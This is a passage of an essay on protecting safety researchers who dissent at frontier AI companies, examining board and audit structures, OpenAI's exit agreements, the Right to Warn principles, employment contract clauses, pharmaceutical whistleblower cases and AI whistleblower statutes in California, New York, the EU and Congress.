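These scores are a poor guide to which company is safest for dissenters. xAI did well on speaking up but scored only 16% for risk governance overall, which suggests that a few good sentences can raise a score considerably. In mid-2025 another rater, the Future of Life Institute, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Neither rating measures what happens to a researcher who uses a company's reporting channel.

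### Proposals for stronger lines

Caputo proposed making OpenAI's existing bodies more independent. The board would have to ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and the team that tests models. Members would have protection from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work so that they would not depend on the company's growth. These changes address the first three of the four questions.

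The fund would be the hardest part to design. It could cover salaries fairly easily, but a team with no guaranteed computing time could run short of it, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. To prevent that, the fund would have to grow with the company's total computing power, which would partly defeat the aim of making it independent of growth. A fixed percentage of computing time, with a delivery schedule that the board checks, might be more practical.

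Caputo accepts that such teams would slow decisions and take resources from useful products. A chief executive could fairly add that a protected team might be wrong or treat every release as too dangerous. That risk justifies letting the board overrule the team, but not letting the chief executive choose its members.

Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal auditor tells the board how far it can trust the risk estimates it gets from the executive in charge of risk. At an AI developer, auditors could check whether the company tests for the right dangers, whether the people who built a model also judged its test results, and whether the company follows its own safety framework.

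In Ines's case, that last check would compare the certificate with the computer logs and show that the test had stopped after three days, so Ines would not have to accuse anyone. The greatest benefit of internal audit for dissenters may be that routine checks can find such failures without relying as often on one employee's courage to report them.

Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. They could take a researcher's warning to the board while keeping sensitive details inside the company. He acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit, that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and that executives can find informal ways to influence auditors. The surveys of auditors suggest that such influence is common. A developer that adopted the proposal would do well to give researchers an outside contact too.

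Few developers have promised anything like this. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for internal audit, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's scored 25% and Google DeepMind's 10%. Meta and Amazon are listed companies that already employ internal auditors, so a zero means only that their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI risk. They could add AI risk to the auditors' duties, which should be easier than setting up a new team.

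Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is handling the most serious risks adequately. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that the code lets each company decide who does this and how. They favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, partly because outsiders add credibility and the company can limit how much secret information each of them sees.

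Gomez and colleagues also discuss how often to audit. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year could miss three releases. Retesting each model would be slow and need rare experts. Auditing the rules for approving releases would be cheaper and rarely delay a release. A sensible plan might be to check those rules every year and the test records before every major release.

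### When the board itself is replaced

All these proposals depend on a board that can stand up to the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A reporting line to the board may offer little protection if the chief executive can outlast the board. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who argues that safety teams will be swept away unless the company's basic structure contains a power that can counterbalance the chief executive.

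This is a serious objection, but the OpenAI case was an unusually hard test. The directors tried to remove a popular founder and gave the public almost no explanation, and employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Staff would have far less reason to revolt against a board that postponed one release by a month. After a law firm reviewed the episode, OpenAI said that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. So the case doesn't show what would happen to a board that acted on a specific safety report.

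Better information might have helped the directors. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important facts from them. Schuett uses the episode to show how much missing information can matter, but he says it is hard to know whether internal audit would have changed anything. A written report from an independent auditor would have given the directors something to show employees and investors, though confidentiality might have kept them from sharing it.

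The objection is stronger over the long term. If a chief executive influences the choice of new directors, the board can fill over a few years with people who share the chief executive's view of the risks, without open conflict or broken rules. The safety team's protection from removal would then depend on directors who see little need for the team, a problem that heads of risk at banks also face.

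Caputo proposes keeping a strong body at the top, protecting the teams below it, and adding outside regulation because neither may be enough. Anthropic's trust is one attempt at such a body, since it is outside the company's management and helps choose the board. But its members also need accurate information, and they get most of it from the company.

It would be safer to let researchers report to at least two bodies that the same person cannot replace, such as the board and a regulator. A new board might ignore Ines's report, but the regulator would still have it. She would still need protection from the company itself. Boeing's certification staff could already talk to the FAA, but many were afraid to report pressure because Boeing decided their pay and whether they kept their jobs.

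## Contractual guarantees: exit terms, equity and the right to publish

An employment contract could protect Ines directly by making it harder or more expensive for the company to punish her. But the contract terms that have mattered most to dissenters at AI developers so far were written to silence people.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity at AI developers vests, or becomes the employee's, in stages, and most people regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a release to keep it. Its standard exit letter (OpenAI, 2024) gave them 60 days to sign, but the attached release lapsed unless they signed it within seven days.

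Anyone who signed agreed not to make disparaging statements to any third party that were likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date. They also agreed to keep the terms secret and gave up claims for retaliation, wrongful termination and whistleblowing, though they could still report to government agencies. In return, they were only allowed to keep equity they already had, and OpenAI could take it back and recover its legal costs if it proved a breach.

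Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he was not free to say everything he knew. A confidentiality agreement protects the company's information, while a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions. If Ines had signed only a confidentiality agreement, she could tell a journalist that she no longer trusted the company's testing, as long as she did not reveal the test results. She could not safely say even that if she had also signed a non-disparagement clause.

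Kelsey Piper made the terms public in a Vox article on 17 May 2024. Futurism quotes Piper's report that former staff could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Business Insider, Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. The signature does not prove that he knew about the provision, since chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

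On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It apologised, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). Under a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees had been released, so some may still be bound.

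The threat of cancelling their equity was enough to get most departing OpenAI employees to sign, and OpenAI may well be right that it never carried it out. No court had to decide whether the threat was lawful. A judge might have asked what the employees were getting in exchange for their silence, since they already owned the equity.

OpenAI also had power over former staff because shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. OpenAI told one former employee who had declined to sign that people without a signed release could not take part in future sales. It later said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) about "stressing" over vested equity that was still locked up and made up a huge proportion of Ho's net worth.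 A promise not to cancel vested shares is therefore incomplete unless the company also promises critics the same chance to sell as everyone else.

Meta has gone further and enforced such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving and later published a critical memoir. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces fines of $50,000 per breach. The ruling did not decide whether the book was accurate. Her case concerned Facebook's conduct, not AI safety, but the clause would have restricted a safety researcher in the same way.

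### The Right to Warn principles

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI. The four who still did signed anonymously. They asked AI developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
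2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

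The first principle would have ended OpenAI's exit agreements. But it covers only vested benefits, so a company could comply and still dismiss a critic whose equity had mostly not vested.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide for herself that the other processes had failed and then publish secrets. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They insisted on the freedom to go public only while the company has no such process, or if the process fails.

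The Future of Life Institute rated nine developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, using evidence up to early June 2026. Four of the items correspond roughly to the four principles, and no developer fully matched all four.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
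| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear right to report to outside bodies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The other five developers, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, scored between 0 and 3 on all four. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so some of these companies may have better policies than their scores suggest. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published full policies, so Google's high scores rest largely on its answers to the institute's survey, and outsiders cannot check the wording of its policy.

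The two published policies protect different complaints. OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its products could harm customers, third parties or society, and gives inadequate safeguards as an example. Ines's view that two weeks of testing is too short would qualify. Anthropic's policy, first published in December 2025, covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI developers, calls the policy partial for that reason in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The falsified test would clearly fall under such a policy, but a complaint that the company's rules were too weak might not.

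Anthropic also publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, after the controversy at OpenAI. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. Meta's score of zero for non-disparagement is consistent with how it treated Wynn-Williams.

A policy is also weaker than a contract, because the company can change it on its own. OpenAI's policy has improved in at least one respect. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it in late 2025 for sending reports to the legal team that would have to defend the company, and the institute gave the revised version full marks for a reporting channel run by an outside provider.

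### Clauses that could protect a critic

The simplest protective term is a for-cause clause, which lets an AI developer dismiss a researcher only on listed grounds. These might include fraud, harassment, serious neglect of duty and deliberate disclosure of specified secrets. As with tenure, the clause should also rule out certain grounds, such as telling the board that a model is unsafe.

Severance pay gives the researcher time to find another job. A year's salary would cost a leading developer very little. But companies usually pay severance only to people who sign a release, and non-disparagement clauses tend to appear in those releases. To protect a critic, the contract would have to fix the payment in advance and state that she can receive it without promising silence.

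For many researchers, equity matters more than salary. An accelerated vesting clause gives them some or all of their unvested equity if the company dismisses them without cause. Corporate lawyers are familiar with the idea because executives often negotiate a similar clause in case they are dismissed after an acquisition.

Such a clause would not help someone who resigns. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. He had worked there for four months, and employees had to stay six months before any equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he left with no Anthropic equity, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Executives' contracts often treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer has given them "good reason" to leave, such as a pay cut or demotion. A safety researcher's contract could add to these reasons the loss of an agreed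 share of computing time or of access to unreleased models. This would protect her against some retaliation short of dismissal. It would not have covered Coxon, who told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do.

Accelerated vesting lets a dismissed researcher keep her shares, but she will then lose money if her warning reduces the company's value. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which probably made his warning more credible. A cash payment based on the share price at dismissal would avoid the problem.

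An arbitration carve-out lets certain disputes go to court when the contract sends all others to a private arbitrator. OpenAI's 2024 release sent almost all disputes to arbitration in San Francisco, with the two sides splitting the arbitrator's costs equally. A carve-out for retaliation claims would let a researcher present her evidence in public. The company would reasonably worry about its secrets, but judges can seal documents and close parts of a hearing.

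Severance and accelerated vesting both depend on how the contract defines cause. If their contracts had denied these benefits to anyone dismissed for misconduct, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni would probably have received nothing at first, because OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. A company that can stop the payment just by alleging misconduct has more reason to allege it. The contract could require the company to place the disputed equity with a third party, in escrow, until someone independent decides whether there was cause. The misconduct exclusion is still necessary, because without it a researcher who wanted to leave with her equity could provoke a dismissal.

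### What a court will enforce

American courts usually award money for a broken employment contract and rarely order the employer to give the job back. California Civil Code section 3390 bars courts from specifically enforcing an obligation to employ someone in personal service. Judges do not want to force two sides who distrust each other to work together, or to supervise them. John McAdams got his post back partly because his contract with Marquette provided for reinstatement.

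Damages are usually the pay the employee would have received, minus what she earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort. In the leading California case, Twentieth Century-Fox had promised the actress Shirley MacLaine $750,000 to star in a musical, then cancelled it and offered her a western instead. In 1970 the California Supreme Court awarded her the full amount, because she did not have to accept a different or inferior job.

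A safety researcher might do much worse than MacLaine. If another developer hired her within a month on the same salary, she might recover only a month's pay, even if her old employer had plainly broken the contract. Her lost equity could be worth far more, but she would have to prove the value of shares that do not trade publicly. A clause that fixes the payment in advance, with a formula based on the latest share sale, makes a claim much simpler. California generally enforces such clauses unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties agreed on it.

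The wording of a for-cause clause matters because of a 1998 decision, *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall*. An insurance brokerage had dismissed a senior executive, Ralph Cotran, after two employees accused him of sexual harassment. He denied it, and a jury found he had not done it and awarded him about $1.8 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It held that an employer bound by an implied promise to dismiss only for good cause had to show that it reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith after an appropriate investigation, not that the misconduct happened.

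That rule is sensible for an ordinary company, which cannot hold a trial before every dismissal. But it would weaken a clause meant to protect dissent, because the company chooses the investigator and decides what to investigate. If Ines's contract said only "good cause", her employer could argue that its investigation of the copied test log was thorough and its conclusion reasonable. The contract should therefore require the employer to prove that the misconduct occurred.

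In a 1994 dispute between the chipmakers Intel and AMD, the California Supreme Court held that an arbitrator may grant relief that a court could not, provided that the relief is rationally related to the contract and the contract does not forbid it. An arbitrator might therefore be able to reinstate a researcher, whereas a court would give her money and a public hearing. Ideally, the researcher would choose between them after the dispute arises, since she may not know in advance which she will need.

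An employer can also silence a researcher faster than the researcher can win a wrongful dismissal claim. Meta obtained an emergency ruling against Wynn-Williams within days of her book's publication, while McAdams waited years for his victory. An arbitrator can easily write an order to stop speaking, but a wrongful dismissal claim needs evidence about what happened and why. A developer could reduce the imbalance by agreeing to keep a researcher on full pay until the dispute ends. Courts generally enforce clauses that silence people, although statutes set some limits.

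### The right to publish, tested on drug research

Ines may want to publish a finding without accusing anyone. If her contract gave her a right to publish after a fixed delay, she would submit the paper to the company, which would have, say, 60 days to ask her to remove trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. She could then publish it whether or not the company liked her conclusion.

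Medical researchers have long dealt with similar terms, because drug companies pay for many university trials. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, the best-selling thyroid drug, with three competing versions. Synthroid's manufacturer, which Boots later took over, paid for the study. By 1990 Dong had found that the four drugs were equivalent, so patients could switch to cheaper ones. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent.

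Boots attacked the study's methods for years. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, accepted Dong's paper. She withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication, after the university's lawyers told her the university would not defend her if Boots sued. The paper appeared in April 1997, after press coverage of the dispute, and estimated that switching could save Americans $356 million a year. A 60-day limit on the company's review would have allowed her to publish years earlier.

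A time limit would have helped Nancy Olivieri less. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was running trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body. The manufacturer, Apotex, helped fund them. One of her contracts gave Apotex control over the release of trial data until a year after the trial ended, so she already had something close to a right to publish after a fixed delay. She came to believe the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform them. In May 1996 Apotex stopped the trials and threatened legal action if she informed patients.

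She told her patients anyway, and in 1998 she published her findings, including a new concern that the drug might damage the liver. Apotex said she had misinterpreted the data. Early in 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her programme, though it soon gave her back control of her patients' care after foreign specialists intervened. In 2001 an inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded that Apotex should not have threatened her and that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to support her properly. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time.

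European and US regulators later approved deferiprone for some patients, so the scientific disagreement did not end entirely in Olivieri's favour. Her patients still had good reason to want the warning at once instead of a year later. A delay clause therefore needs an exception that lets a researcher warn the people at risk, or a regulator, immediately when the danger is urgent.

After these and other disputes, universities became more careful. In 2005 Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert published a survey of 107 administrators responsible for research contracts at US medical schools. More than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether the results should be published. They disagreed much more about other terms.

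| Term in a contract for a drug trial | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor bars researchers from sharing data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| Sponsor inserts its own statistical analysis | 24% | 47% | 29% |

The right to publish had become normal at medical schools, while control of the data was still negotiable. Data may matter even more in AI safety, because nobody outside the developer can repeat an experiment on an unreleased model. If Ines could publish her conclusions but not her test logs, the company could say she was mistaken.

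Medical schools also had help refusing bad terms. In 2001 a group of leading medical journals announced they would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. A drug company that wanted the prestige of those journals had to accept their conditions. AI developers can publish on their own websites, so a similar rule at AI conferences would put less pressure on them.

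Dong and Olivieri worked for universities, but Victor DeNoble's position was closer to a safety researcher's because his employer sold the product he studied. The tobacco company Philip Morris hired him in 1980 to study how nicotine affects the brain. He and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a common sign that a drug can be addictive. A journal accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it. In 1984 it closed their laboratory and dismissed both men. When they tried again to publish, Philip Morris threatened them with legal action, and their confidentiality agreements kept most of the work from the public for another decade.

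In April 1994, Philip Morris's chief executive and six other tobacco executives told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, pressed the company to release DeNoble and Mele from their agreements, and both testified two weeks later. Other scientists had already published similar animal experiments, so the public did not depend entirely on DeNoble's work with rats. His results were still important because they showed what a tobacco company had known.

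With a right to publish after 60 days, DeNoble could have released the paper in 1983, unless the company had dismissed him first. The clause would therefore have to survive dismissal and cover work already done. It would not have saved his laboratory, and Philip Morris could have avoided the risk of publication by never hiring him. An AI developer that offered the right might likewise stop assigning people to research that could embarrass it, and the right would not help a researcher whose experiment the company refused to run.

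Much AI research would still be useful after a 60-day delay, since major models come out every few months. A warning about a model due for release next week could not wait that long, so Ines would have to take it to the board or a regulator instead.

### What it costs to speak

A for-cause clause and accelerated vesting can each reduce the expected financial cost of dissent. Suppose Ines has $3 million in unvested equity and believes that objecting to a release carries a 20% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from objecting is 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000. If a for-cause clause cuts the chance of dismissal to 5%, her expected loss falls to $150,000. It falls by the same amount if the chance stays at 20% but 75% of her equity vests on dismissal, because she then risks only $750,000.

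Most people dislike a small chance of a huge loss more than these averages imply. The last column of the table shows how much Ines would pay to avoid the risk if she has $1 million in other savings and every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, a common assumption in economics.

| Arrangement | Chance of dismissal | Loss if dismissed | Expected cost | Cost to a cautious researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
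| No protection | 20% | $3,000,000 | $600,000 | about $970,000 |
| For-cause clause | 5% | $3,000,000 | $150,000 | about $270,000 |
| 75% vesting on dismissal | 20% | $750,000 | $150,000 | about $160,000 |
| Both | 5% | $750,000 | $37,500 | about $41,000 |

A cautious researcher would therefore prefer the vesting clause to the for-cause clause, because it limits the worst outcome. The public might prefer the for-cause clause, because it would keep more objectors in their jobs. If 100 researchers in her position objected, about 5 would lose their jobs under the for-cause clause and about 20 under the vesting clause. A researcher who lost her job could not test the next model and object again, and she would know less with every release.

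The two clauses are less separate in practice than in the table. Accelerated vesting makes dismissal more expensive for the company, which in this example would give up $2.25 million in equity. That might make a manager hesitate, but it would hardly stop a leading developer determined to remove someone. The calculation also leaves out lost salary, reputation and friendships, as well as retaliation short of dismissal.

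Some evidence suggests that people speak up more when losing a job costs them less. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2021) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits. These benefits reduce the financial loss from dismissal without making dismissal less likely, so they are closer to accelerated vesting than to a for-cause clause. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator (summarized in Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020). The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not mostly frivolous. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

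*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar abstract of the same research, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This figure is an extrapolation, since there was no such law to observe. If 10 of every 100 safety researchers who saw a danger would report it today, that increase would raise the number to about 14.

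Research on rewards also suggests that money influences the decision to report. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined appeals-court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could earn by reporting fraud against the US government. Larger rewards led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a greater share of them, which suggests that the extra cases were not weak.

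Safety researchers differ from the workers in both studies. Unemployment benefits replace a few hundred dollars a week, whereas a researcher may lose millions, so the financial deterrent is larger. But researchers can find well-paid work more easily than most people. A factory worker who reports a dangerous machine is often protecting herself, and she can call an inspector who knows what a safe machine looks like. Ines would be protecting strangers from a danger that may never happen, and there might be no regulator able to judge whether she was right.

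## Whistleblower statutes and what they leave uncovered

A contract protects Ines only if her employer signs it, whereas a whistleblower statute applies without the employer's consent. But the statute protects less than tenure does. A university must prove cause before it dismisses a tenured professor, regardless of what she said or to whom. A whistleblower statute covers certain disclosures to certain recipients, and a court usually considers them only after the employee has lost her job.

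Whether the law protects a whistleblower can depend on whom they told. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers whistleblowers double back pay. In 2018 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because the act protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had told only his employer.

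### California's SB 53

California has the only US law in force that was written to protect whistleblowers at AI developers. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines tests models for dangerous abilities, so she almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who happened to see the falsified test log would not qualify, nor would contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill, according to its own analysis. The engineer could still use section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a superior or a government agency.

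A covered employee may report that the developer has broken the act itself. The act requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, whereas ignoring such a policy might previously have broken no law. If the two-week test is part of the published framework, Ines can now report that managers falsified it without having to show that anyone might be hurt. She probably can't do this if the test appears only in an internal handbook.

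She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's or user's control.

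Ines's specialty fits this definition badly. She tests whether a model can assist in cyberattacks, but the act covers assistance only with weapons. If a model helped a human hacker shut down a hospital network, the definition might not cover it, however many patients died, because a human was directing the attack. It would probably cover a model that the hacker had left to carry out the attack on its own. A researcher would have to guess which scenario was more likely before she knew whether the law protected her warning.

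The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that arrived just after a quarterly briefing could therefore reach the directors almost three months later, when the model it concerns might already be on sale.

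SB 53 comes closest to tenure in its rule on temporary court orders. If there is reasonable cause to believe that a developer has retaliated, a judge can issue an order before trial, and an appeal does not suspend it. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. A researcher could in principle be back at work within weeks. But the order cannot stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, such as copying a file to her laptop. If the company gave that as its reason, the court would have to decide early on whether it was the real one.

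Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. That duty is useful because the rules are hard to guess. An employee who reported a serious danger to the wrong person could lose protection she would have had if she had sent the same report to the right one.

### New York's RAISE Act and an older, broader law

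New York nearly adopted similar protections. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, included a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. An amended version signed in March 2026 removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also bars private lawsuits over violations, including those by employees (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

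The removal did less damage than one might expect, because the amended act leaves existing rights alone and New York's general whistleblower law is already broad. Section 740 of the Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, bars employers from retaliating against someone who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She does not have to identify a broken law or predict a minimum number of deaths. The law also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects people who object to such a practice or refuse to take part in it. Ines could refuse to sign the test certificate if the practice met that standard.

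Section 740 also covers reports "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". This helps safety researchers, because an employer might otherwise argue that a researcher who reported a danger was just doing her job, not whistleblowing.

In other ways New York's law is weaker than California's. An employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the disclosure, and it need not prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and will not act. The law does not protect a researcher employed in San Francisco, even if New Yorkers use the model she is worried about.

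### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act, and this protection has applied since 2 August 2026.

The directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and colleagues who help a whistleblower, among others. They may report internally or go straight to a public authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office. They may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for good reasons unconnected with the report.

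Its main limit is that the employee must have reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, although a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. This limit may matter less for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Releasing a dangerous model after careless testing could therefore be a breach.

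A researcher in an AI developer's Paris or Dublin office could use these rights, but one in California probably could not, even though her employer must obey the AI Act when it sells the model in Europe. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the directive, but a British law from 1998 protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it breaks no law.

### The federal bill

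No U.S. federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI developers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect those who report a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a research institute, considers this second protection the bill's most important feature because whistleblowers would not have to identify a broken law.

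The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak defences against foreign theft would probably have qualified, though he would still have had to show that it contributed to his dismissal.

Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. AIWI supports the bill but notes that its protection does not extend beyond former employees and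 contractors.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act follows a long American tradition of protecting whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces that tradition to a 1978 law for nuclear workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists no later action.

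In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. But filing an amendment does not add it to the bill. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered other amendments to the same bill, including some of Grassley's, "to lie on the table", where they can stay indefinitely. Neither the original bill nor the amendment had become law by early December 2026.

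### Warning a manager about a lawful but dangerous plan

Suppose Ines's company completes the two-week test honestly and plans to release the model. Her results suggest the model could disable a hospital's computers with little human help. No rule forbids the release. She tells the head of research that the release should wait, and a month later she loses her job.

SB 53 would protect her if she had reasonable cause to think that a single attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. New York's law and the federal bill would not require a disaster that large, but the federal bill would protect her only if she reported that the company had failed to respond properly. The EU directive would protect her if she reasonably thought that the release breached the duty to reduce systemic risks.

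The word "specific" could still cause trouble. Federal civil servants have long had protection for disclosing a substantial and specific danger, and Teresa Chambers's case shows how judges interpret the phrase. Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway with too few patrols. The government dismissed her in 2004. An appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and in 2010 it held that the law protected her warning. She returned to work in early 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

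Chambers could cite accidents that had already happened. Ines has a test result, which is weaker evidence but still concrete. Her original complaint, that two weeks is too short for a model this capable, would be much harder to defend as specific. Longer testing might reveal a danger, but until someone does it, she cannot say what the danger is. The laws therefore give the least help to a researcher who objects that the company has not tested enough.

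### Talking to an outside evaluator

None of these laws lists private evaluators such as METR among those to whom an employee may report. SB 53 would protect a disclosure to a federal authority, which presumably includes the US government's AI testing centre, but not the same disclosure to METR. The Right to Warn letter asked companies to let employees report to a suitable independent organisation, but no American legislature has made that a legal requirement.

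Tomek Korbak, one of those dismissed in October 2026, says OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the misconduct went further. Even if Korbak is right, his conversations with METR would probably not count as protected disclosures under SB 53.

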